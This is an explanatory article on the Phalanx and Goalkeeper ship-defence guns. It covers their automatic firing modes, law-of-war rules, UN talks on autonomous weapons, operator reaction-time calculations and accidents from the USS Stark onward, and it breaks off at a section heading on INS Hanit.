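# Phalanx, Goalkeeper and human control: why ship-defence guns that can fire by themselves are usually judged acceptable

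## Close-in guns and the question of human control

Phalanx and Goalkeeper are close-in weapon systems (CIWS), radar-equipped guns that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Phalanx is American and fires 20-millimetre rounds, and Goalkeeper is a larger Dutch design. Both have an automatic mode, in which the gun finds a target, checks it against preset rules and fires without anyone approving that particular shot. By most definitions, this makes them autonomous weapons. Yet most of the governments, lawyers and campaigners who worry about autonomous weapons consider these two acceptable, usually on the grounds that people keep enough control over them.

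On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, reported no injuries or damage. According to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), the missile was less than a nautical mile (1,852 metres) away when Phalanx destroyed it. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the likely speed of Houthi cruise missiles as about 1,100 kilometres an hour, or about 305 metres a second. If this missile was typical, the crew had about six seconds left before it hit.

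A sailor's role in those six seconds depends on how the crew has set the gun. In manual mode, the computer picks out the missile, classes it as a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor at a control panel fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer fires the gun itself and then checks whether it has destroyed the target, while the sailor watches and can override it to break off the engagement. Most of the steps are the same in both modes, but if the sailor does nothing, the gun still fires in automatic mode, while in manual mode the missile hits the ship. The navy wanted the gun to work this way, and Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes the guns as built for automated responses faster than human reactions.

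### Selecting, engaging and supervising

Selecting a target means deciding which object to apply force to, and engaging it means applying that force. A pilot who locks a homing missile on to a particular aircraft has selected the target, even though the missile then steers itself until it hits. When a close-in gun is in automatic mode, the crew has decided only what kind of object it will fire at.

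The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. The weapon applies force when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as a radar signature combined with a speed and direction. It need not contain any artificial intelligence. The ICRC names close-in guns and mines as examples. The people who activate such a weapon do not choose the specific object that will set it off, and they probably won't know in advance when or where it will fire.

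Military writers classify the human role by its place in a "loop" of decision and action. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the target, as with Phalanx in manual mode. A person is *on the loop*, or supervising, if the weapon will fire unless that person stops it, as with Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor at the panel. People are *out of the loop* if they have no part in the decision once the weapon is active, as with a contact mine. Switching Phalanx from manual to supervised automatic mode moves it from the first category to the second, so judgements about Phalanx apply to a way of using it rather than to the gun itself.

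The boundary between on and out of the loop is not sharp. A supervisor is on the loop whether they have an hour to object or six seconds, and critics have asked whether a six-second veto counts as control at all. This doubt goes back to the start of the public debate. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the two groups' definition included robots under limited human supervision as well as those under none. The 2012 report treated close-in weapon systems as a sign of where weapons development was heading.

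### Three rules of the law of war

The legal assessment of these guns depends mainly on three rules, all older than the debate about autonomy. *Distinction* allows a force to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is practicable to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one.

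The guns' defensive purpose makes no legal difference. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so each engagement by a close-in gun has to satisfy all three rules.

A missile flying at a warship is among the easiest cases for distinction. It is a military objective by nature, meaning that its own character makes it a lawful target, whereas a hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. The worry is that the guns could fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft that fits the profile of a threat. Proportionality also matters, because Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, and the rounds that miss could hit civilians when they fall.

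It is harder to say which precautions are required, because the duty extends only to what is practicable in the circumstances, and very little is practicable in six seconds. The ICRC argues, however, that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed, such as a human check before firing. Destroyers like the Gravely carry missiles with a much longer range, which give a person more time to decide. The official who spoke to Military Times declined to explain why the ship had used Phalanx.

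Lawyers also disagree about when a person must make any judgement that the law requires about each attack, since nobody judges each shot the gun fires automatically. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person must act. On this view, before switching to automatic, the crew must be satisfied that every shot the gun might fire will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the mode is on. The ICRC thinks such foresight is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

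### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have argued about this mostly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981 and has 128 member states. The treaty consists of a short general text and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. One affirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, and another that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons.

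According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, the most recent task of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Because the group works by consensus, any one state can block a result, including states whose navies use these guns. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On its face, that description includes a close-in gun in automatic mode.

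In November 2026 the member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. No treaty therefore specifies how much human control is enough. Most people use the standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Criteria for what it requires come from national policies, research institutes and bodies like the ICRC.

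### Four grounds and two questions

People who pass the guns as acceptable usually rely on some mix of four grounds:

- The targets are anti-materiel and fixed in kind, so the gun fires at missiles and similar objects that match a preset profile, and not at people.
- Activation is short, because crews switch to automatic mode when they expect an attack and leave it afterwards.
- Operation is supervised by a sailor who can break off an engagement.
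- The use environment is limited to a small space around a ship, usually at sea, where few civilians are likely to be.

The ICRC's account of timing helps show how these factors are connected. A crew that must foresee every possible shot has an easier job if few kinds of object can trigger the gun, little time passes between activation and firing, and hardly anyone else is nearby. Supervision is meant to deal with whatever the crew failed to foresee.

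Three of the four grounds match the ICRC's account of how militaries use autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that militaries generally use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, that they use most of them only where civilians are absent or kept out, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It mentions the fourth ground, short activation, only later, among the limits it wants a treaty to impose. The ICRC gives no figures to support "generally" and "almost all", and it adds that present practice does not address every legal and ethical concern.

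The first ground also needs qualification. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact file, lists high-speed aircraft alongside missiles among the threats that Phalanx engages automatically, and the current version can also counter helicopters and small boats. An aircraft is an object, and a fighter jet is a military objective by nature, but there is usually somebody inside it, so a gun classed as "anti-materiel" because it aims at objects can still kill people.

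Whether the guns meet the published criteria is a separate question from whether anyone would have chosen those criteria if the guns had not already been in service. If nobody would have, meeting the criteria is a much weaker reason to accept the guns.

The second question arises from the order of events. Production of Phalanx started in 1978, and the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first one in 1980. A UN human rights investigator first warned the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology" in 2010. The campaigners' call for a ban followed in 2012 and the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, by which time Phalanx had been at sea for more than thirty years. Blanchard and Goussac observe that the early warnings rested on predictions about future technology, because existing autonomous weapons had not raised significant legal or ethical concerns, particularly among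 the public. The guns were therefore already presumed acceptable when the debate began. If the people who wrote the criteria for acceptable use based them on the features of ordinary naval practice, the guns were bound to pass, and passing would be no evidence that those features are the ones that matter.

The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, partly because this restriction is "grounded in present practice". It expects such a rule to work best if states agree on it before anyone builds autonomous weapons for other kinds of target, and it counts the early bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers among the most successful of their kind. This is sensible diplomacy, because a rule that lets navies keep their guns is more likely to succeed in a forum that works by consensus. But ease of agreement, though a reason to choose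 the criterion, is unrelated to whether sailors control the gun.

The ICRC's second argument for the same restriction does not depend on the guns. A crew makes its legal judgement when it activates the weapon, but the shot comes later, so the target's legal status has to stay the same in between. A missile's status does, but a lorry's can change when soldiers borrow it for an afternoon, and a soldier's can change in the seconds it takes to surrender.

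Mines also count against the idea that familiarity fully explains why these guns are accepted. Under the ICRC's definition, mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons, and they were in use long before close-in guns. States still banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, while leaving anti-vehicle mines lawful. The first ground relies on the same distinction between people and objects, which was in treaty law well before anyone applied it to ship-defence guns.

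States turned against mines because of the number of victims. Close-in guns have no comparable record, which may mean that the four grounds work as their defenders think. It may also reflect how seldom the guns fire at a real attacker. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* described the Gravely's shot as the first use of Phalanx in the Red Sea conflict, although Houthi forces had by then launched dozens of drones and missiles at ships there. With so few engagements, a low number of victims is weak evidence about the quality of human control.

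## 1967 to the 1980s: why the guns were built to fire by themselves

On 21 October 1967, four months after the Six-Day War, two small Egyptian boats fired Soviet-designed Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said and sank her. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the sinking caused a major panic in the world's navies. Their air defences were built to shoot down piloted aircraft. They had almost nothing that could stop a small missile flying low over the water, and even small countries could afford such missiles.

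The sinking sped up work that had already begun. The US Navy had tested an early form of Sea Sparrow, a short-range defensive missile, at sea in February 1967, eight months before the attack. But this missile was rather crude, according to Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021), a history on a naval blog, and the navy also ordered a gun as a last resort. It wanted the gun quickly, so the designers used an existing one, the M61 Vulcan, a six-barrelled rotary cannon that American fighter aircraft carried and that the army had mounted on a vehicle for air defence. The Pomona division of General Dynamics automated the army's version.

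A prototype went aboard USS King in 1973. Testers put another on the retired destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham and fired several kinds of missile at the ship, and the gun shot all of them down. In 1977 trials aboard USS Bigelow, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy radar jamming. The first production orders followed in 1978. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists 23 systems for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers.

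Exocet missiles hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, raising new doubts about ships' defences against missiles. From November 1983 the US Navy spent a year firing at a Phalanx on the test ship Stoddard, sometimes with live warheads. It used the results to design the next version, Block 1, which could also defend against missiles diving from high up.

Speed was one reason to automate the gun, and the wish for a self-contained weapon was another. According to Naval Gazing, automation let the designers make a unit that a shipyard could add to almost any vessel at short notice. Phalanx needs a clear circle of deck 5.5 metres across, electricity, cooling water and data on the ship's heading. In 1984 the navy began fitting it to noncombatant ships, which generally lack a destroyer's radars and trained air-defence team. Kunstmann describes Phalanx as a standalone defence that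 was in service before Aegis, the navy's ship-wide combat system, was fully operational. The wish for a self-contained weapon would have favoured an automatic gun even if missiles had been slow enough for human reflexes.

Goalkeeper combined a gun and a radar that two companies had developed separately. The gun is General Electric's GAU-8/A, a seven-barrelled 30-millimetre cannon best known from the American A-10 attack aircraft. According to Warships Unarchived (2025), a blog that draws on Dutch sources, a shipborne prototype called the EX-83 appeared in 1975. Hollandse Signaalapparaten, a Dutch radar maker now called Thales Nederland, then joined the gun to its Flycatcher radar. The Dutch navy already knew the radar, and a demonstration in November 1979 convinced it of the gun's value too. Goalkeeper entered service in 1980.

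Bennema and Willemsen (1988), two Dutch defence researchers, counted the Eilat and the Falklands among the events that had prompted intense work on naval air defence. But they added that such attacks did not set the standard for the typical NATO scenarios that helped to shape Dutch purchases. Those scenarios presumably involved more missiles arriving closer together, the situation in which a person has the most trouble approving each shot.

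### One engagement, from search to the next target

Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation by a manager at the manufacturer Raytheon, divides a Phalanx engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it looks in each direction every two-thirds of a second. NavWeaps gives ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) as the distance at which it picks up a target. The software then starts a track, a running record of the object's position, course and speed, and applies three tests:

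- Is the object getting closer? The software discards anything moving away.
- Could it manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
- Does its speed fall between a set minimum and maximum?

All three tests concern motion, and none identifies the object. When people say that Phalanx fires only at missiles and similar objects, they are describing what usually flies at a warship in this way. Even the speed reading can be wrong. The first version's radar could read the motion of a helicopter's blades as the helicopter's own speed, so the helicopter seemed to approach much faster than it was. The operator can also change the speed limits by hand, so the target profile is less fixed than the first of the four grounds suggests.

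If a track passes the tests, the software ranks it against the others. The software can handle up to six threats at a time. At about five nautical miles, a second radar locks on to the target to track it more precisely. The gun opens fire at about two nautical miles according to NavWeaps, or at 2,000 yards (1.8 kilometres) according to Naval Gazing.

Its rounds are heavy metal darts with no explosive, originally made of depleted uranium and now of tungsten. A dart can detonate the missile's warhead or damage the missile's body so badly that the airflow tears it apart.

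Correcting the aim depends on automation more than any other part of the design. A missile covers hundreds of metres while the rounds are in the air, so the gun has to fire at a predicted position. Phalanx's radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the missile. The computer works out how far from the missile the rounds will pass and moves the gun to bring that distance to zero, a method called closed-loop spotting. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that this makes the gun about ten times as lethal. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun fires a round every 13 milliseconds, too fast for a human gunner to make these corrections.

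The software counts a target as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The gun then moves to the next threat or stops firing. Rounds that miss can travel 5.5 kilometres when the barrel is elevated to 45 degrees, so the "small space around a ship" that makes the guns acceptable has to be several kilometres wide. On land, the US Army uses rounds that destroy themselves in the air, because people may live where intact rounds would land.

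Goalkeeper follows much the same sequence. According to NavWeaps, it can track up to thirty targets and engage the four most urgent. It keeps its bursts short to save time for the next target, and it can probably deal with two pairs of low-flying missiles only five seconds apart. Its tracking radar uses two frequencies because a missile close to the sea produces a second echo, reflected off the water, that looks like another missile below the real one. *Goalkeeper* (2024), a leaflet from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which now makes the gun, explains that the higher frequency gives a narrow beam and accurate tracking at very low altitude.

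The makers advertise the guns' autonomy. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx* (2024) calls Phalanx the only close-in system in service that can do everything from search to kill assessment autonomously. That claim is hard to reconcile with Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract*, which describes Goalkeeper as fully automatic and lists kill assessment among its functions.

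### Friend or foe

Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Phalanx does not use these answers, so a friendly aircraft that approaches the ship on a threatening course, at a speed within the limits, passes the same tests as a missile. Goalkeeper uses IFF to rule out friendly tracks.

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, since one that gives no valid answer may also be a civilian aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Both guns therefore rely mainly on how the object moves. On major warships, Phalanx can also take data from Aegis. A Phalanx crew can identify aircraft by other means too, and can keep the gun out of automatic mode while friendly ones are near.

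### The published figures

Official sources publish less about the guns' range than about the guns themselves, and FAS lists the range of Phalanx as classified. The effective ranges below come from NavWeaps and the Phalanx reaction time comes from Naval Gazing, so these figures are less certain than the calibres.

| | Phalanx | Goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Calibre (maker's figure) | 20 mm | 30 mm |
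| Rounds per minute (maker's figure) | 3,000 or 4,500 | 4,200 |
| Total weight (maker's figure) | 6.2 tonnes | 9.9 tonnes |
| Magazine | 1,550 rounds | 1,200 rounds (maker's figure) |
| Firing time at the full rate | about 21 seconds | about 17 seconds |
| Effective range | 1,490 metres | about 2,000 metres |
| Reaction time | about 3 seconds to react to a new target | 5.5 seconds from detection to kill, against a missile at twice the speed of sound |

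The Phalanx reaction time ends when the gun is ready to engage, while the Goalkeeper reaction time includes the firing and ends when the missile is destroyed.

### The modes and the sailor at the panel

Manual and automatic mode differ only at the "recommend fire" step of Martin's sequence, where manual mode requires a sailor to act before the gun fires. The gun corrects its own aim in both modes, so the designers could have kept automatic aiming and left out automatic firing. The need for automatic aiming therefore doesn't justify automatic firing.

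Phalanx also has a standby mode, in which it engages nothing. According to the official investigation of a 1987 missile attack on the frigate USS Stark, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), neither a lieutenant nor a fire-control technician had moved the gun from standby to "AAW Manual", the manual mode for anti-air warfare. So changing the mode was evidently a job for the people on watch. The technician supervised the gun from the combat information centre, where the crew follows radar tracks and directs the weapons, and also had to run a fire-control radar.

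The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he explained that in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His account gives some support to the claim that crews use automatic mode sparingly, but he was describing only one ship.

Martin also lists "integrated" operation, in which the gun works as part of the ship's wider defences. FAS describes a later version of Phalanx in which the ship's command system controls the gun's mode and its "doctrine", meaning its preset rules of engagement. People still set up the command system, but they may make the important choices earlier and further from the gun.

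Operators of the early Phalanx versions had no camera view from the gun. The panel showed the gun's own assessment, including its recommendation to fire, and the operator could check this only against the ship's other sensors and lookouts. Block 1B, which first went to sea in 1999, 19 years after Phalanx entered service, added an infrared camera. *Last line of defense*, by Raytheon's parent company RTX, presents the camera as a way for operators to see and identify targets before engagement. Goalkeeper has a television camera on its mount, which its operator can use as a backup, and a later Dutch upgrade added colour and infrared cameras.

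In automatic mode, the operator's override works best before the first shot. FAS lists burst lengths of 60 rounds, 100 rounds or continuous fire. At the full rate, a 100-round burst lasts 1.3 seconds, so an operator who recognises a mistake only when the gun starts firing may not react before the burst ends. Other limits work without the operator. For example, mechanical stops and software keep the gun from firing into its own ship, and the software ends an engagement once it registers a kill.

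### How many seconds are left for a person

The time available depends on where the gun detects a missile, where it has to open fire and how fast the missile flies. Naval Gazing says the gun detects a missile at about 6,000 yards (5,486 metres) and opens fire at 2,000 yards (1,829 metres), so the missile covers 3,657 metres in between. The table shows the time available for a missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 306 metres a second, and for one at about twice the speed of sound, at 680. The calculation assumes that the gun needs 3 seconds to react and that a trained operator needs 2 seconds to notice the recommendation and press the button, without thinking about whether the recommendation is right.

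| | 306 metres a second | 680 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to opening fire | 12.0 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| After the gun's reaction time | 9.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| After the operator's reaction time | 7.0 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The bottom row shows the time left for judgement. Against the slower missile, an operator has about seven seconds to consider whether the target is what it seems to be. Against the faster one, the operator has practically no time, and would fire too late if they needed 3 seconds to react instead of 2.

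NavWeaps' ranges would give the operator much more time. If Phalanx detects a missile at ten nautical miles and opens fire at two, the operator has about 43 seconds against the slower missile and 17 against the faster one, after the same deductions. The two sources can't both be right about the same version of the gun, and the disagreement is hard to settle because the range is officially secret.

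The shorter firing range fits better with the gun's other figures. Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second. If they lost no speed in the air, rounds fired at a slower missile 1,829 metres away would meet it 1.3 seconds later, about 1,430 metres from the ship and just inside the gun's effective range of 1,490 metres. Rounds fired when the missile was two nautical miles away would meet it at about 2,900 metres, nearly twice the effective range. This supports Naval Gazing's account of when the gun fires, but not its account of when the gun first detects the missile. Earlier detection would give the operator more time.

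Goalkeeper's published reaction time of 5.5 seconds provides a separate check. It is based on the gun opening fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and destroying it at 300. At 680 metres a second, the missile must be about 4 kilometres away when the 5.5 seconds begin. The gun spends 3.7 seconds getting ready and 1.8 seconds firing. If an operator took 2 seconds to approve the shot after the gun was ready, the missile would be only 140 metres from the ship when firing began. Even if the gun hit the missile at that distance, the ship might not survive, because a broken missile keeps moving and can spray the ship with debris and burning fuel.

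These sums support automatic firing against a fast missile that the gun detects late, but less so against a single subsonic missile like the Styx or the Exocet. A sailor in manual mode could probably engage one of those in time if the gun was ready and the sailor was watching the panel. The case for automatic firing is stronger when several missiles arrive together, because the seven seconds must then be shared between targets. It is also stronger when the sailor has been watching an empty panel for hours and may take longer than 2 seconds to react.

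Seven seconds is too short for some of the most important checks. The Stark investigation quotes the rules that American ships in the Persian Gulf had to follow when an unidentified and possibly hostile aircraft approached. The crew was to ask by radio for its identity and intentions, and to repeat the request until it got a satisfactory answer or a warning became appropriate. This has to happen while the aircraft is still far away. By the time a close-in gun is about to fire, the operator can act on what the crew already knows but has almost no time to find out anything new. In automatic mode the operator can only veto firing, and only within a few seconds, so most of the judgement about friendly and civilian aircraft has to come before anyone switches the mode on.

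### How widely the guns spread

Phalanx became the most widely deployed system of its kind. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* counts about 900 systems built by February 2007, in 22 navies. Goalkeeper sold far less well, and its maker reports just over 50 systems delivered. One likely reason is that Goalkeeper is heavier and has a magazine below the deck, so a shipyard cannot simply bolt it on.

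Phalanx and Goalkeeper are a small part of a larger group of air defence systems, which includes land-based missiles as well as naval guns. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 militaries use such systems. A strict rule against automatic firing would therefore affect many more countries than those that own the two guns.

Phalanx remains in wide service. RTX says that every US Navy surface combatant carries it, and in September 2025 Kunstmann described it as the fleet's standard point-defence system. In the late 1990s, longer-range missiles seemed likely to replace it, and the US Navy did not plan to put it on its newest destroyers. The navy changed its plans after the attack on USS Cole in 2000, when it wanted a defence against small boats.

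Some of Goalkeeper's main users are phasing it out. Britain has removed it from its ships and replaced it with Phalanx on some of them. The Netherlands upgraded its 16 systems to keep them useful until at least 2025, and Janes, the defence publisher, reported a Dutch plan to replace them with the Rolling Airframe Missile and guided 76-millimetre shells. Current lists of Goalkeeper's users still include the Netherlands, along with Belgium, Chile, Peru, Portugal, Qatar and South Korea.

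A ship that replaces its guns with missiles can still fire automatically. The US Navy already uses SeaRAM, which combines the Rolling Airframe Missile with Phalanx's radar and control system. It lets a ship defend itself autonomously at a longer range than the gun.

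## 1987 to 2006: accidents, and ships hit when the gun did not fire

People arguing about whether crews can trust a close-in gun to fire by itself often cite five incidents, all involving Phalanx. In three, the gun hit, or reportedly hit, people or ships on its own side. In the other two, missiles killed sailors on ships whose crews had not set the gun to engage. Several popular accounts include details that the record contradicts or does not support, and correcting them affects which of the four grounds each case counts against.

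### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx did not fire, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

Three days later the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that his crew had had only a few seconds to react. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also said that they were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the formal investigation for the U.S. Navy, found that the gun had been in standby during the entire attack. He also found that the crew had much more than a few seconds. The officer running the combat information centre that evening was Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, and Sharp's findings give this sequence:

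| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | Brindel visits the centre, hears that an Iraqi aircraft is flying south and tells Moncrief to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | The technician who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet |
| 20:57 | Brindel goes to his cabin |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send the pilot a standard warning, and Moncrief answers "No, wait" |
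| 21:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the centre notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile, and the crew radios him for the first time |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the other follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew therefore had eleven minutes between detecting the aircraft and the first hit, and they had the authority to act. The rules of engagement made a commander responsible for protecting the ship and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Moncrief could have ordered the gun out of standby. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct Moncrief in an emergency and could also have stepped in. He had come to the centre on administrative business and was sitting at the weapons control console.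 When Moncrief told an ensign to man that console, the ensign first had to ask the executive officer to get up.

Manual mode would have helped only if someone had taken the absent technician's place at the panel where the gun's recommendation to fire would have appeared. Automatic mode did not require anyone at the panel. An analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, an American association for naval professionals, argues that Moncrief should have put Phalanx on automatic and altered course once the Mirage turned toward the ship. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz, her crew turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the decoys while they waited for the pilot to answer the radio.

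It is far from certain that automatic mode would have saved the Stark. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the arc the gun could cover according to the Naval Institute analysis, and the ship never turned to bring her weapons to bear. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a wrongly connected wire in its elevation circuitry, and the fault was still there when the ship sailed that morning. The crew had not fired the gun for training or calibration since 22 March.

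Brindel knew about the fault but did not report it to his superiors. His combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in "Battle Short", a setting that keeps equipment running despite faults, and a replacement for the suspect part was on order. Early press reports quoted unnamed technicians who said the gun had needed a computer part that was unavailable. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* quoted an official who had no evidence for this. Sharp's findings suggest that the technicians were at least partly right.

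Most of the navy's later changes concerned fire. The first missile did not explode, but it did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1988), a high-level panel's recommendations included better insulation, smoke control and fire pumps, and Congress provided $64 million for damage-control equipment. The navy also modified the rules of engagement for the Gulf. *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* (Los Angeles Times) reports that a navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but the navy reprimanded them instead, and both left the service. Censors blacked out most of Sharp's opinions and recommendations before the navy released his report, so he may have proposed changes to the gun or its procedures that remain secret.

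### USS El Paso, 1989

On 11 October 1989, two American amphibious ships, El Paso and Iwo Jima, were taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Something from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley. The other sailor survived.

In the first two days, the navy described a routine exercise and said that "unidentified objects" from the gun, either shrapnel or projectiles, had hit the two men. Phalanx rounds contain no explosive, so any shrapnel would have come from the target or something else the rounds had struck. In the usual retelling, which goes much further than the navy's statements, Phalanx shot down a target drone, treated the falling drone as a continuing threat and fired again, this time with Iwo Jima in the way.

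The story of the second burst is at least consistent with how the gun works. If a damaged drone stayed in one piece and kept coming, the gun might not register a kill, and the drone could still meet its criteria for a threat. The early version fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so a 100-round burst lasted two seconds and left a supervisor little time to step in.

In its early statements, the navy did not say which mode the gun was in or who had authorised the firing, and it announced no change of procedure. Whatever the mode, somebody had allowed a live firing with another ship within range. That decision, made before the gun selected a target, was the easiest point at which to prevent the death.

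### USS Jarrett, 1991

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi troops in Kuwait. The battleship's crew launched flares and chaff, a cloud of metal strips that produces a false radar echo. The usual account is that the Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, targeted the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds are supposed to have hit the Missouri, injuring nobody.

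On this account, the gun did not aim at the missile and miss. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* is consistent with this, reporting that Jarrett's Phalanx did not fire on the missile because the missile was out of range. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, a short official summary, does not mention Jarrett. It says that decoys confused the missile and that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down close behind the battleship. These accounts do not rule out that Jarrett's gun fired a burst at the chaff.

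However, the usual account does not explain why the gun would have fired at chaff, which drifts with the wind once it has spread. The gun is supposed to ignore anything below a minimum speed. The radar may have detected the chaff while it was still moving fast from the launch, or the crew may have set the limit low. If either explanation is right, the gun operated according to its rules, which did not exclude the chaff.

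The Missouri carried four Phalanxes of her own. According to The War Zone, they went from standby to automatic engagement during the attack, but none of them fired. The missile passed behind the ship, so it may have failed the guns' test of whether an object could hit her. Alternatively, Gloucester may have destroyed it first. These four guns were in automatic mode and harmed nobody, but accounts of the fifth gun, which did fire, rarely mention them.

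### Yugiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was taking part in a multinational exercise some 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, was towing a target for the ship's gunners when Yugiri's Phalanx shot the aircraft down. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up. Neither was seriously hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pilot's Wife Gets Japanese Apology*.

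A Japanese navy official quoted in The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) thought a mechanical problem might be to blame, and American and Japanese officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition until an inquiry was complete. In October, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese Defense Agency had instead blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain. Later accounts add that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the Intruder had left the area the gun could engage. If so, a person ordered the shot, and the accident is a poor example of a gun acting alone.

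The gun's rules could not have prevented the mistake. A towing aircraft and its target fly the same path at the same speed, and the aircraft arrives first. Without an IFF check, Phalanx could not identify the aircraft as friendly, so a person had to keep the gun from engaging anything until the aircraft was clear.

The time that person had depended on the length of the tow cable, for which published figures range from 100 metres to 6 kilometres. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, gives the Intruder's speed as 340 knots (175 metres a second) and places the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, so the target would have reached any given point more than 30 seconds after the aircraft. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* cites an American figure of about 2.5 miles, which gives roughly 25 seconds.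 It also cites a Japanese defence official who said the cable was 100 metres long, which gives 0.6 seconds.

If the cable was 100 metres long, the exercise would have been reckless in any mode, since even a 60-round burst lasted 1.2 seconds. With either of the longer cable lengths, the crew had time to let the aircraft pass and fired too soon, which fits the finding of human error better.

### INS Hanit, 2006

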